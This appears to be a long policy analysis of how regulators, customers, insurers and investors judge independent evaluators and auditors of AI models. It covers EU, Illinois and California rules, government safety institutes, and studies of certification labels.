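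Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison with bank examiners works against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks get whole rotating teams of examiners, who have decades of practice. METR has six people at Anthropic. Krell expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents, and suggests treating the arrangement as a pilot until their number grows with the models' abilities. The Hugging Face investigators relied on AI agents to read their material, which suggests he is right about the volume. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more enthusiastic in the same article, and called METR's access the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

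Rotation makes examiners less dependent on the banks they work closely with, because an examiner who will soon move to another bank has less reason to keep the current one happy. METR could rotate staff between Anthropic and OpenAI, but a ban on working at two companies at once, which the developers discussed in October, would make this harder.

The law also puts bank examiners in a stronger position. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and the regulator they work for can order the bank to change its practices. Anthropic chose METR and gave it access voluntarily. But METR can publish its conclusions, while bank examiners' reports usually stay confidential. METR has to convince readers who, in November at least, could not see most of the evidence, whereas an examiner only has to convince a regulator who can see the same evidence and has the power to act on it.

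## Which evaluators regulators accept

Bank regulators employ their own examiners, but AI regulators mostly rely on evaluators chosen by the developer, so they need rules about whose work to accept. These rules are fairly good evidence of what regulators trust, although a regulator short of staff may accept an evaluator because it has nobody better.

Most of the rules concern whether the evaluator is independent of the developer. The clearest rule about an evaluator's country is in the EU's system for certifying high-risk AI.

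### Europe's code for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives developers one way to show they comply. A developer that signs it promises to have independent outsiders, as well as its own staff, evaluate its models.

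An outside evaluator counts as independent if it has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer or its affiliates, and the developer doesn't control its conclusions. It also needs expertise in the relevant risk, experience evaluating models, sound information security and an agreement to protect trade secrets. None of these conditions restricts the evaluator's country, so a firm in Bangalore qualifies on the same terms as one in Paris.

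The developer must give outside evaluators adequate access, information and time. It may not store or analyse their questions or the model's answers without their permission, since it could otherwise train its next model to pass the same test. The provisions on outside evaluators don't mention subcontracting. The developer is responsible to the Commission for the whole risk assessment, whoever did the testing.

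A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm, and the new model must score no more than trivially higher than the older one on quick benchmark tests. The older model must either have reached the market before the Code came out in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment.

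This exemption is probably most useful for smaller and cheaper models, because a new flagship usually outperforms its predecessor. A developer shouldn't be able to use it to raise capability in small steps, since a model that skipped part of the full assessment can't serve as the next point of comparison. But the developer runs the benchmark tests itself, so whether an outsider evaluates the model depends on the developer's own results.

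A developer can also go without an outside evaluation if it searches for a qualified evaluator and finds none. The search must start early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. If it fails, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The think tank interface recommended a similar four-week search, partly because new evaluators would be more willing to enter the market if they could count on demand.

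The failed-search exemption is weak because the developer sets the terms of the job. If evaluators turn down a rushed or badly paid contract, the developer could report that it found nobody. The Code's requirements on time and access should limit this, but the 20 business days it gives for an evaluation are only guidance, and developers often allow much less. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days but got four, after it had already reduced the scope of its work. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

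### Scoring evaluators on independence

Few experienced evaluators have no ties to developers. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments but, according to NPR, it discloses that working with unreleased models and using products for free "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but the two have a joint business group. Under the Code's definition, it is unclear whether either tie counts as dependence.

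The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, is working on a more precise test. It plans to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposal with the AI Office in July 2026 and suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office published its response on 21 October and said its view could change.

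A score can reflect degrees of independence. An evaluator that gets 5% of its income from one developer has less to lose than one that gets 80%. But the AI Office would be wrong to simply add the independence score to the expertise score. In the earlier worked example, the chance of finding a danger is multiplied by the chance of reporting it, so an expert who never reports bad news is useless, however skilled.

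The AI Office consulted people with an interest in the outcome. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited people and organisations with experience of evaluating these models or serious work on how to govern such evaluations. Some of them will presumably want good scores, but it would be hard to write sensible criteria without them because so few other people know the work.

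### Experts the Commission appoints

The European Commission can also evaluate a model without relying on the developer's choice of evaluator. Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model when it lacks the information to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The AI Office can run the evaluation itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts. A developer that refuses access faces a fine.

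The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July 2026, sets detailed rules for these evaluations. The Commission can demand source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the machines that run the model, and any access that the developer's employees have. It can also ask for more access than employees get, and make the developer switch off logs that would show what the evaluators are doing.

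The regulation's test of independence is broader than the Code's. The Commission must consider an expert's ties to any AI provider, including shared owners, managers, staff and resources, and contracts from at least the previous 12 months. These ties don't automatically disqualify the expert. METR and Apollo Research both signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, so the Commission would have to consider those agreements before appointing either to evaluate a Google model. The Commission must also consider whether it has appointed the expert before, but the regulation doesn't specify whether this counts for or against the expert.

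The Commission normally chooses experts through an open call, which it can use to build a standing list. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use a public procurement procedure. The developer may object to an expert and give reasons, but the Commission may end the appointment on that ground only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. A developer would therefore struggle to use an objection to remove a strict evaluator.

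### Certifying high-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, some of which need approval from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess whether products meet the law. The Act's rules for notified bodies cover subcontracting and foreign evaluators, both of which the Code leaves open.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 33 Subsidiaries of Notified Bodies and Subcontracting* reproduces the rules on subcontracting. A notified body may subcontract specific tasks if the subcontractor meets the Act's requirements for notified bodies. The notified body must inform its supervising authority and take "full responsibility" for the subcontractor's work. This makes clear who is to blame when a distant firm makes a mistake, which is unusual because AI safety evaluation otherwise has no equivalent of the lead auditor's signature.

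The provider, the company that makes the system, must also agree to the subcontracting. This requirement protects the provider's secrets, but the provider could also use it to refuse a firm because that firm is known for being thorough.

Under the European Commission's *Article 39*, a body established under the law of a non-EU country may do the work of a notified body only if the EU has an agreement with that country and the body meets the Act's requirements or an equivalent standard. According to one of the Act's recitals, reproduced by Springlex (2024), the Commission should pursue mutual recognition agreements, in which each side accepts the other's assessments.

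The EU probably cares more about supervision than distance here. A notified body's approval has legal force, so an authority has to be able to check the body's work and withdraw its status. An agreement between governments can make this possible abroad, much as access for PCAOB inspectors made it possible to supervise foreign auditors. Under the Code, the developer remains answerable to the Commission even if the Commission can't supervise its evaluator.

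| | Code of Practice | Experts appointed by the Commission | Notified bodies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What they assess | General-purpose models with systemic risk | General-purpose models | High-risk AI systems |
| Who chooses them | The developer | The Commission | A member state authorises them |
| Independence | No dependence on the developer under evaluation | Ties to any AI provider considered | Must meet the Act's requirements |
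| Subcontracting | Not mentioned in the provisions on outside evaluators | Not mentioned in the articles on experts | Allowed, if the provider agrees |
| Who answers for the work | The developer | The Commission, on whose behalf they act | The notified body |
| Foreign evaluators | No restriction in the definition | No restriction in the articles on selection | Only under an agreement with their country |

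### Audits in Illinois and auditors in California

Illinois was the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in early July 2026. The act requires developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

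The audit requirement applies to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year and starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the act takes effect. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, only the state's Attorney General can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer just above the threshold, the maximum penalty for a first violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

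Under the act, the auditor checks compliance but doesn't have to test the model, so the audit resembles the compliance reviews that Homewood and colleagues proposed. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* describes a separate duty to publish a safety framework, which must cover third-party evaluations among other subjects. A developer could pass the audit even if its framework called for weak tests.

According to DLA Piper (2026), the act requires that auditors be independent, have appropriate experience, have access to all the material they need, and follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. None of the listed requirements concerns the auditor's country.

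Illinois officials may learn less from an audit than the auditor does. DLA Piper notes that the act gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted report, although the developer must keep it while it deploys the model and for five years afterwards. The Attorney General could presumably try to obtain the report in an investigation. Until then, the state may be in much the same position as public readers of METR's November assessment of Anthropic, who had to trust its conclusions without seeing most of the evidence.

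OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. California's frontier AI law of September 2025 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act of December 2025 require transparency reports, safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections, but no annual outside audit. The Illinois act closely follows the definitions and thresholds of both laws, including the amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California or New York could therefore add an audit requirement without redesigning the rest of its law.

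On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 has the state set up a process for designating "independent verification organizations", according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. These organisations could then assess AI systems and models. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

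An earlier version of SB 813, which the California State Assembly analysed, defined an independent verification organisation as an AI auditor that the state had designated for its demonstrated expertise. Its audits could check compliance with state law or apply an advanced safety standard. The final act is only 1,669 words long, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813*, so much probably depends on how officials carry it out. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the act the first framework of its kind in the US.

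Illinois requires developers to have an audit but lets them hire their own auditors. California will vet auditors, but its new laws appear not to require an audit. If a developer hired a California-designated organisation for its Illinois audit, Illinois would have some assurance that the auditor was competent without having to vet it.

Outside evaluation is still voluntary at the federal level. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord in September 2026, promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. A company could keep that promise by working with either an auditor of its procedures or an evaluator of its models. According to DLA Piper, independent audits are also under consideration in the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress.

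Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators will keep accepting poor terms until the law requires third-party evaluations and specifies how extensive they should be. He thinks the companies now have all the bargaining power. The Illinois audits may help a little from 2028, because a developer that must hire an auditor can't reject every one that asks for more time, although it can still choose the one that asks for the least.

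### What government institutes test

A government can also avoid relying on private evaluators by testing models itself. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which Britain's AI Security Institute wrote before taking its present name in February 2025, describes how the institute does this. It was then testing whether models could manipulate users, act for long periods without human control, or help people carry out chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It also tried to break the safeguards meant to prevent such harms.

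The institute planned three levels of testing. The lightest would take one to two weeks and use automated tests to flag possible problems. If those tests suggested a worrying increase in ability, staff would spend another one to two weeks trying to draw out more of what the model could do. For large jumps in ability, experts would probe the model for several weeks, sometimes alongside experiments on whether people do a task better with the model's help.

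By these estimates, the 10 to 14 days' notice that Kasten describes would be enough for the light tests or perhaps the middle level, but not for the most thorough level. Developers are probably keenest to release the models that most need thorough testing.

A government evaluator has two advantages over a private one. It can use secret intelligence about likely attackers, and it doesn't need the developer's money. But the institute thought the science was too young for any independent evaluation to certify a system as safe. It saw its tests as a snapshot, useful for checking a company's claims and helping the company improve. A regulator that treated a good result as a certificate would give it more weight than the institute did.

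By then the institute had also begun joint testing with its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both have since tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards. The American institute decided to use an outside company for some other kinds of testing.

### The US institute and Scale AI

In 2025 the US institute reached an agreement with Scale AI, a company known for supplying training data to AI developers. Scale AI announced that its research lab and the institute would design new evaluations together, possibly covering mathematics, reasoning and coding. Developers of any size could volunteer to have Scale test their models and choose whether to share the results with the institute and its foreign counterparts.

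Letting developers choose whether to share their results with the institute would make the shared results hard to interpret. In an invented example, 100 developers each have a model tested, and 30 of the models do badly. If all 70 of the other developers shared their results but only 10 of the 30 did, the institute would see 80 results, of which 12.5% were bad. The true figure would be 30%. This gap would exist even if Scale had done every test perfectly.

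Scale argued that without outside testing, governments would have to build their own testing infrastructure, which would be slow and expensive and probably couldn't keep up with demand. Scale had an interest in this argument because it was selling outside testing. Limited government capacity is a reason to use contractors, but it doesn't make their results more trustworthy than a government's.

Later in 2025, Meta bought a large minority stake in Scale. It is unclear how this affected Scale's arrangement with the institute. A customer could reasonably worry that Scale would go easy on Meta's models. Meta's rivals could worry about showing Scale their unreleased models and about whether it would judge them fairly.

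Those worries would count differently under the EU's two definitions of independence. Under the Code, an evaluator must not depend on the developer whose model it tests, so Scale might qualify to evaluate an OpenAI model if its conflict-of-interest policies were good enough. If the Commission were choosing its own expert, it would have to consider Meta's stake whichever company's model was being evaluated. The Commission's broader test seems better suited to an industry where developers invest in their suppliers.

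### Trust or shortage

A regulator that accepts an evaluator hired by the developer may trust that evaluator, or it may have no practical alternative. Comparing the EU's rules for evaluators that developers hire with its rules for those the Commission appoints can help show which explanation applies. The Commission wrote the regulation on its own appointees, but it only endorsed the Code, which independent experts drafted and which covers the evaluators that developers hire. The Commission has limited money and staff for either kind of work, but its occasional investigations need far fewer people than developers' routine evaluations of every major model.

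The Commission chooses its own experts, looks at their ties to the whole industry and can demand more access for them than employees have. The Code lets developers choose their evaluators, accepts ties to other companies and asks only for "adequate" access. The difference gives a rough idea of how much more independence the Commission would want if evaluators were plentiful. It is rough partly because different people wrote the two sets of rules, and partly because the Commission's own evaluations may lead to fines, so it needs experts whom a developer's lawyers can't easily discredit.

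Some provisions seem to respond to a shortage of qualified evaluators. The failed-search exemption would make little sense if there were plenty of them. The extra year before Illinois audits begin may also give auditors time to set up, although developers need time to prepare too.

Other provisions show a distrust of developers that has little to do with a shortage of evaluators. The Code and the Illinois act call for outsiders, even though developers have the most evaluation staff and it would have been cheaper to let them evaluate and audit themselves. The Commission's power to switch off a developer's logs also suggests that it doesn't fully trust developers not to interfere with an evaluation.

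On this evidence, regulators are more wary of a developer's control over an evaluation than of the evaluator's distance from the developer. None of the EU's rules requires evaluators to work on site, and only the rules for notified bodies treat foreign evaluators differently.

### Shared methods, but no shared verdict

Governments could make up for a shortage of evaluators by accepting one another's results. This would most likely start in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

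The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have so far agreed on some methods. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* advises third-party evaluators on how to choose existing tests, run them and score the answers. It recommends always scoring answers in the same way, so that differences between models' scores don't come from differences in marking. How far evaluators should standardise the questions depends on the purpose of the evaluation, because a wording that suits one model may make another look less capable than it is.

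Suppose an institute in Singapore tests a model on a set of questions without first trying out different instructions and tools, and the model gets 40% right. An institute in London does try them out first, and the same model gets 70% on the same questions. (These figures are invented.) Both use the same answer key, but the Singapore institute measured typical use, while the London institute came closer to measuring what a determined attacker could achieve. A regulator that received only the Singapore result could easily underestimate the danger.

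Britain's AI Security Institute says that agreed methods should make evaluations by different institutes easier to compare. But the guidance covers only automated tests. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people, all of which bear directly on safety. The institute had warned earlier that automated tests alone can't support strong claims.

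The guidance also doesn't explain how to interpret results. Two institutes could follow it exactly, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is safe to release. This is far from mutual recognition, in which one country's regulator would accept another country's finding as its own. In Scale's announcement, developers would test once and share the results with several institutes, but each institute is free to ignore them.

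Members have also run tests together. An institute can have more confidence in a foreign result if its own staff helped produce it, though how much more it should have depends on what they did.

### Countries that supply the questions

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the role of every member in the network's three published joint tests. It distinguishes control over what to test and how from control over the resources needed, such as computers, money and access to models. The institutes that led each test also ran the models.

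Kenya, the only African member, moved from labelling data in the early work to designing tasks. In a 2025 test of AI agents led by Singapore and the UK, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated material into Kiswahili and helped analyse the cybersecurity results. The published records don't show Kenya running any of the models, but that doesn't prove it was unable to.

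Wealthier members can also lack control over testing. Adan and colleagues give the EU's AI Office as an example, because it ran tests that others had designed. The Commission can demand access to everything inside a developer, but it still needs people who know what to look for.

Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects from late 2022 to the end of 2025. African teams that designed an evaluation without controlling the resources never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small and includes only projects with enough public documentation to study. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have enough computing power.

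Adan and colleagues define independence more broadly than the Code, which requires an evaluator to be independent of the developer. They say it must also be independent of whoever supplies the computers and model access, since a supplier can end an evaluation by withdrawing them. For this reason, they treat free credits from a provider as giving only partial control. By that standard, METR's free use of developers' models would make it less independent too, although METR has much more money to fall back on than most African evaluators.

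Regulators in countries without these resources have little use for rules about which evaluators to accept, because they depend on whatever evaluations others choose to run. A Kenyan regulator that wants to know whether a new model can write convincing scam messages in Kiswahili may find experts in Nairobi to write the test, but it may still need a foreign institute or the developer to run it, and to run it again when the next model comes out.

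## What customers, insurers and investors do with an outside evaluation

Unlike regulators, most customers cannot set conditions for evaluators or demand evidence from developers, and few will read an evaluation report. They are more likely to see a certification label, a logo that a company may display once its AI product has passed an audit. Experiments have had mixed results on whether these labels raise trust at all, but they show fairly clearly whom people want to issue the labels.

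### A Swiss label

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 people and a survey of 302 Swiss adults whose ages and genders matched the census. Each survey participant picked one high-stakes scenario (medical diagnosis, hiring or a loan decision) and one low-stakes scenario (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison). They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI in each scenario and how willing they would be to use it. The researchers then showed them the Digital Trust Label, a real label from a Swiss foundation, and asked them to rate both systems again as if each had earned it.

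In the high-stakes scenarios, average trust rose from 49 to 58 and willingness to use the AI rose from 53 to 61. In the low-stakes scenarios, trust rose from 67 to 73 and willingness from 72 to 76. For hiring alone, willingness rose from 36 to 64.

These figures probably overstate the label's effect. The study had no control group, and everyone rated the systems first without the label and then with it. In between, they answered questions about how important the label's criteria were and whether the label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision. Participants could easily have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

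Survey participants also said, in their own words, who should award such a label. About 49% named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and 5% a company. Interviewees wanted auditors with no financial ties to the organisations they audit, so few of them would have chosen Irregular or Accenture, which has a joint business with Anthropic.

But awarding a label is different from doing the tests. For the Digital Trust Label, the foundation provides the criteria, outside auditors carry out the audit, and a committee of experts checks their report. A customer sees one logo, so if she trusts the foundation, she also ends up trusting auditors she has never heard of. A government label could likewise be based on a contractor's tests, and the 49% who wanted the government in charge might not know or mind.

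### Which certifier people trust

*In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect people's trust in an AI system, though trust did increase among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This may be because a respected issuer makes a seal effective, or because people who trust institutions are more willing to trust AI.

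In *How to Certify AI*, Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024) tested the certifier's importance more directly, using conjoint experiments with 203 participants in Germany. In such experiments, people judge several versions of a product and researchers work out how much each feature contributed to the judgements. The choice of certifying organisation mattered most for how trustworthy the AI seemed. The criteria and frequency of certification had a moderate effect, and self-certification had a negligible one.

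Trust also depended on what the organisation had certified. For high-risk uses, participants put more trust in a certificate for the AI application itself than in one for the company's development process or management. This is sensible, since a well-run company can still sell a dangerous product. For low-risk uses, a certificate for the company's management of AI worked best.

Not everyone wants an outside certifier, though. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), one person wanted a central body so that companies couldn't make up their own labels. Others thought access to the certification framework would let them check for themselves that it worked as they expected. That view is reasonable for someone with the skills and time to check.

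None of these findings concerns the evaluator's distance from the AI system, so they can't show whether a customer would prefer an evaluator who worked at the developer's offices to one who tested the model over the internet. Researchers could test this by giving buyers the same favourable report in four versions, which would credit either the developer's staff or an independent firm and say that the work was done either on site or remotely. Lyubimov and colleagues used a similar design with mock jurors.

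### Trust in a product that nobody tested

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, asked people about MyJob, a fictional AI system that decides whether a job applicant gets an interview. Some participants saw a label certifying it as trustworthy. In the first experiment, with 128 people, the label raised their intention to use such a system by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. In the second, with 232 people, the same label raised it by 2.2 points.

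The second experiment also included a label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI. It raised trust more than the plain label did, and it raised intention to use by 2.5 points. The list gave participants a better idea of what a certifier would look for, but they learned nothing about how well MyJob performed, because it was fictional.

The third experiment recruited 846 people through the survey company Prolific to represent the UK population, and the effect shrank to about 0.55 points. The first two samples came from social media and direct messages, and most of those participants lived in Germany. Everyone in the third experiment also learned what AI certification labels were, including people who saw only unlabelled systems. The smaller figure is therefore probably the better guide to how the general public would react.

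Responding to a label without reading the audit can be reasonable. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) describes a theory of persuasion in which people either think an argument through or rely on a cue that takes little effort. A label is such a cue, and relying on it saves a customer time and works well enough if certifiers usually refuse bad products.

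How much a label should reassure anyone depends on how often the certifier refuses dangerous systems, which the logo doesn't show. Suppose 10% of the AI systems that apply for a label are dangerous (an invented figure). By the formula given earlier, the chance that a labelled system is dangerous is still 10% if the certifier approves everything, but 1.1% if it refuses nine in ten of the dangerous ones.

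Some of the people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed saw this problem. They noticed that the label didn't cover how accurate an AI was, and some worried it could lead to "blind trust". One called the criteria "Beautiful words, but all blah blah blah." Only 2 of the 12 interviewees thought the criterion "fair user interaction" meant what they had expected.

Real labels can be just as general. Know Center (2026), an Austrian research centre, awards a seal that it says stands for verified quality and transparency and for responsible use of AI. It describes itself as an independent qualifying body. A customer who sees only the seal has to trust Know Center's word on both the quality and the independence.

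### Products without a label

A missing label is also ambiguous. Scharowski and colleagues point out that as long as labels are voluntary, customers can't tell whether the product failed the audit or the company never applied.

*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) tested a graded alternative, a label like a traffic light that runs from low to high trustworthiness. The study showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants. Higher grades raised trust, intention to use the product and the price people thought the product was worth. Participants rated products with no label about the same as products with a middling grade.

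If real customers behave like this, the maker of a poor product has a good reason to avoid the label. Displaying a low grade would reduce customers' trust, while they would treat a product with no grade as average. Most grades displayed under a voluntary scheme would then be good, and customers would overrate the unlabelled products.

Customers who know that labels exist may become more suspicious of products without them. De Almeida and colleagues found that people who had seen a labelled AI system trusted an unlabelled one less and were less inclined to use it. But the researchers told participants that the second system had no certification label, and a company selling an unlabelled product is unlikely to mention that. With such distrust, a safe product from a company that refuses to buy a meaningless label could lose customers to a worse product that has one.

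### What people do with their money

Most of these experiments measured what people said they would do. In surveys cited by Tausch and colleagues, about 71% of investors who had used a robo-adviser (software that invests a customer's money) said professional designations or certification were very important in choosing a financial adviser. Tausch and colleagues then ran an experiment that came slightly closer to measuring an actual decision.

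In one experiment, 520 people were asked to imagine investing inherited money through an online bank. The first group had a robo-adviser with no further information about it. The second had a robo-adviser that a reliable agency had certified as unbiased. The third had one with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system has some property for every possible input. Such a proof could show, for instance, that the software recommends a low-risk portfolio to every customer who wants to avoid risk, whereas ordinary testing can cover only some customers. The fourth group had a certified human adviser who worked remotely.

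The form of quality assurance had almost no effect on trust or on how much people invested. The median investment was higher with the verified adviser, at €65,000 against €50,000, but the difference was only descriptive. The study's abstract puts the inheritance at €10,000, so at least one of these figures must be a misprint. Participants in an earlier study by Wischnewski and colleagues had wanted verification more than any other kind of assurance, although they understood it least.

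The researchers next told participants whether the investment had succeeded or failed, and this single result had a much larger effect on their trust. One result is poor evidence, because a good adviser can lose money in a bad year, but it is much easier to understand than a proof. The mock jurors who judged failed audits also gave a known outcome more weight than it deserved.

Warnings can change people's opinions more than their conduct. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people on AI that flatters its users or agrees with them too readily. A label warning of this and another describing its effects each lowered trust in the AI by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how far its advice swayed people. Similarly, the loan officers described earlier rated remote audit work as riskier in one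 study but lent just as readily in another.

One possible reason why some labels don't raise trust is that people already trust the product enough. Tausch and colleagues mention a "trust tipping point", above which a label adds nothing. That would fit the Swiss label's larger effect in high-stakes scenarios, where trust started lower. But de Almeida and colleagues varied the stakes in their third experiment and found no significant difference in the label's effect.

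*Why So Skeptical* describes an experiment with 757 people on the seals that websites display. Those who were sceptical of a seal mistrusted the company more, felt less protected and suspected that the company was trying to manipulate them. A developer that displays a label customers don't believe in could be worse off than one with no label.

### Business buyers

A company that buys an AI system can ask questions that an ordinary customer can't. ForHumanity's *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0* explains how to organise such a purchase. (AAA stands for AI, algorithmic and autonomous.) A team of technical experts specifies what the system must do and advises the purchasing department. The buyer then assesses the vendor and the system separately, carries out due diligence and monitors the contract after the purchase.

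Assessing the vendor and the system separately is useful because a reputable vendor can sell a product that nobody has evaluated. Monitoring the contract matters because ForHumanity notes that these systems can change in real time. ForHumanity is a charity that also writes certification schemes and designed the guidance to fit them, so it has an interest in buyers asking for certificates.

Buyers also need a way to judge the evaluator. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends a framework of the skills evaluators need, regular assessments against it, and public registers of members. It also recommends that the bodies that oversee evaluators publish the outcomes of disciplinary cases. A hospital could then look up an evaluator it had never heard of.

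### How an insurer could price an evaluation

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that the value of independent certification depends on whether institutions can price it into commercial choices. Insurance is a good place to look for this. An insurer loses money if it relies on an evaluation that missed something, so its prices would be better evidence of its beliefs than its answers to a survey.

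Suppose a dangerous AI system costs its insurer $1 million in claims on average (an invented figure). Using the probabilities from the earlier worked example, the insurer should expect claims of $100,000 for an unevaluated system, about $49,000 after a clean report from the contractor and about $21,000 after one from the embedded evaluator. If the insurer can tell the two evaluations apart, it can charge about $28,000 less for coverage after the embedded evaluator's report, so the developer has a reason to pay up to that much more for the deeper evaluation.

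An insurer that knows only that a system "passed an independent audit" would have to charge everyone the same premium. If the two kinds of evaluation were equally common, the insurer would break even at about $35,000. But developers would get the same discount for either, so most would choose the cheaper evaluation even though the deeper one was worth the extra money, and the premium would rise towards $49,000.

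An insurance policy that requires an outside audit is weak evidence that the insurer trusts evaluators, because the insurer may want a document to point to if it later disputes a claim. A premium that depended on who the evaluator was or how much access they had would be much stronger evidence.

Insurers could also cover the evaluators themselves. Partnership on AI would require evaluators to carry professional indemnity cover if the insurance market is mature enough to offer it. This cover pays clients who lose money through an evaluator's mistakes. An evaluator with a record of missed dangers should then pay more, but insurers would need years of claims before they could set prices this way.

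### Why share prices are hard to read

Unlike Form AP, AI evaluations often come out at the same time as bigger news. Developers tend to publish evaluation results in a system card on the day they release a model, and investors probably care more about the model. If the share price then rose by 3%, nobody could say how much of the rise was due to the evaluation.

A report published on its own date, such as METR's November assessment of Anthropic, would allow a cleaner test of investors' reactions for a developer with publicly traded shares. But the direction of the price change would still be hard to interpret. Investors who believed METR's finding that progress had doubled might buy, expecting higher revenue, or sell, expecting an accident or new regulation. If both groups were equally large, the price might not move even though everyone believed the report, and trading volume would be more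 informative.

Prices respond mainly to surprises, so researchers would learn more from a refusal to certify or an evaluator's resignation than from another clean report about how much weight investors give to evaluations.

### Telling a deep evaluation from a shallow one

Suppose two vendors offer a hospital similar AI assistants with the same seal. One evaluator spent three days putting questions to the public version. The other spent a month with the filters off and read the vendor's internal test results. The hospital would need answers to questions like these to tell the difference:

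| What to ask | Sign of a shallow evaluation | Sign of a deeper one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which system did the evaluator test? | No version or date | The version on sale, with a list of later changes |
| What could the evaluator see? | Only the public product | The model without its filters, internal records, and a list of anything the vendor refused |
| How long did the work take? | A few days before release | Several weeks, with time to investigate surprises |
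| Who set the pass mark? | The vendor | The evaluator, before it saw any results |
| How many systems have failed? | None, or the certifier won't say | A published number |
| Who could change the report? | The vendor had to approve it | The evaluator, which marks any redactions |

The first four questions are mainly about how likely the evaluator is to find a danger, and the last two about how willing it is to report one. An investor reading a developer's offering documents could ask the same questions. After the incidents at Irregular, a buyer would also want to know whether the evaluator must tell the buyer about faults discovered later.

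A shallow evaluation may be adequate for an AI that recommends music. It becomes a problem when a hospital pays for a deep evaluation, or thinks it has, and gets three days of questions. Grades like Pfeuffer's traffic light don't solve this because they show how well a product did but not how thoroughly it was tested, so a green light after three days could be weaker evidence of safety than an amber one after a month.

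Even good answers to these questions don't show how many dangers an evaluator misses. A certification scheme could measure that by planting hidden faults in a test model and counting how many each evaluator finds. If an evaluator found 6 out of 10, the best estimate of its chance of finding such a fault would be 60%, although with so few faults the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* recommends a related check, a periodic review of whether certifiers are consistent with one another. That would expose a certifier much more lenient than the rest, but not a mistake they all made.
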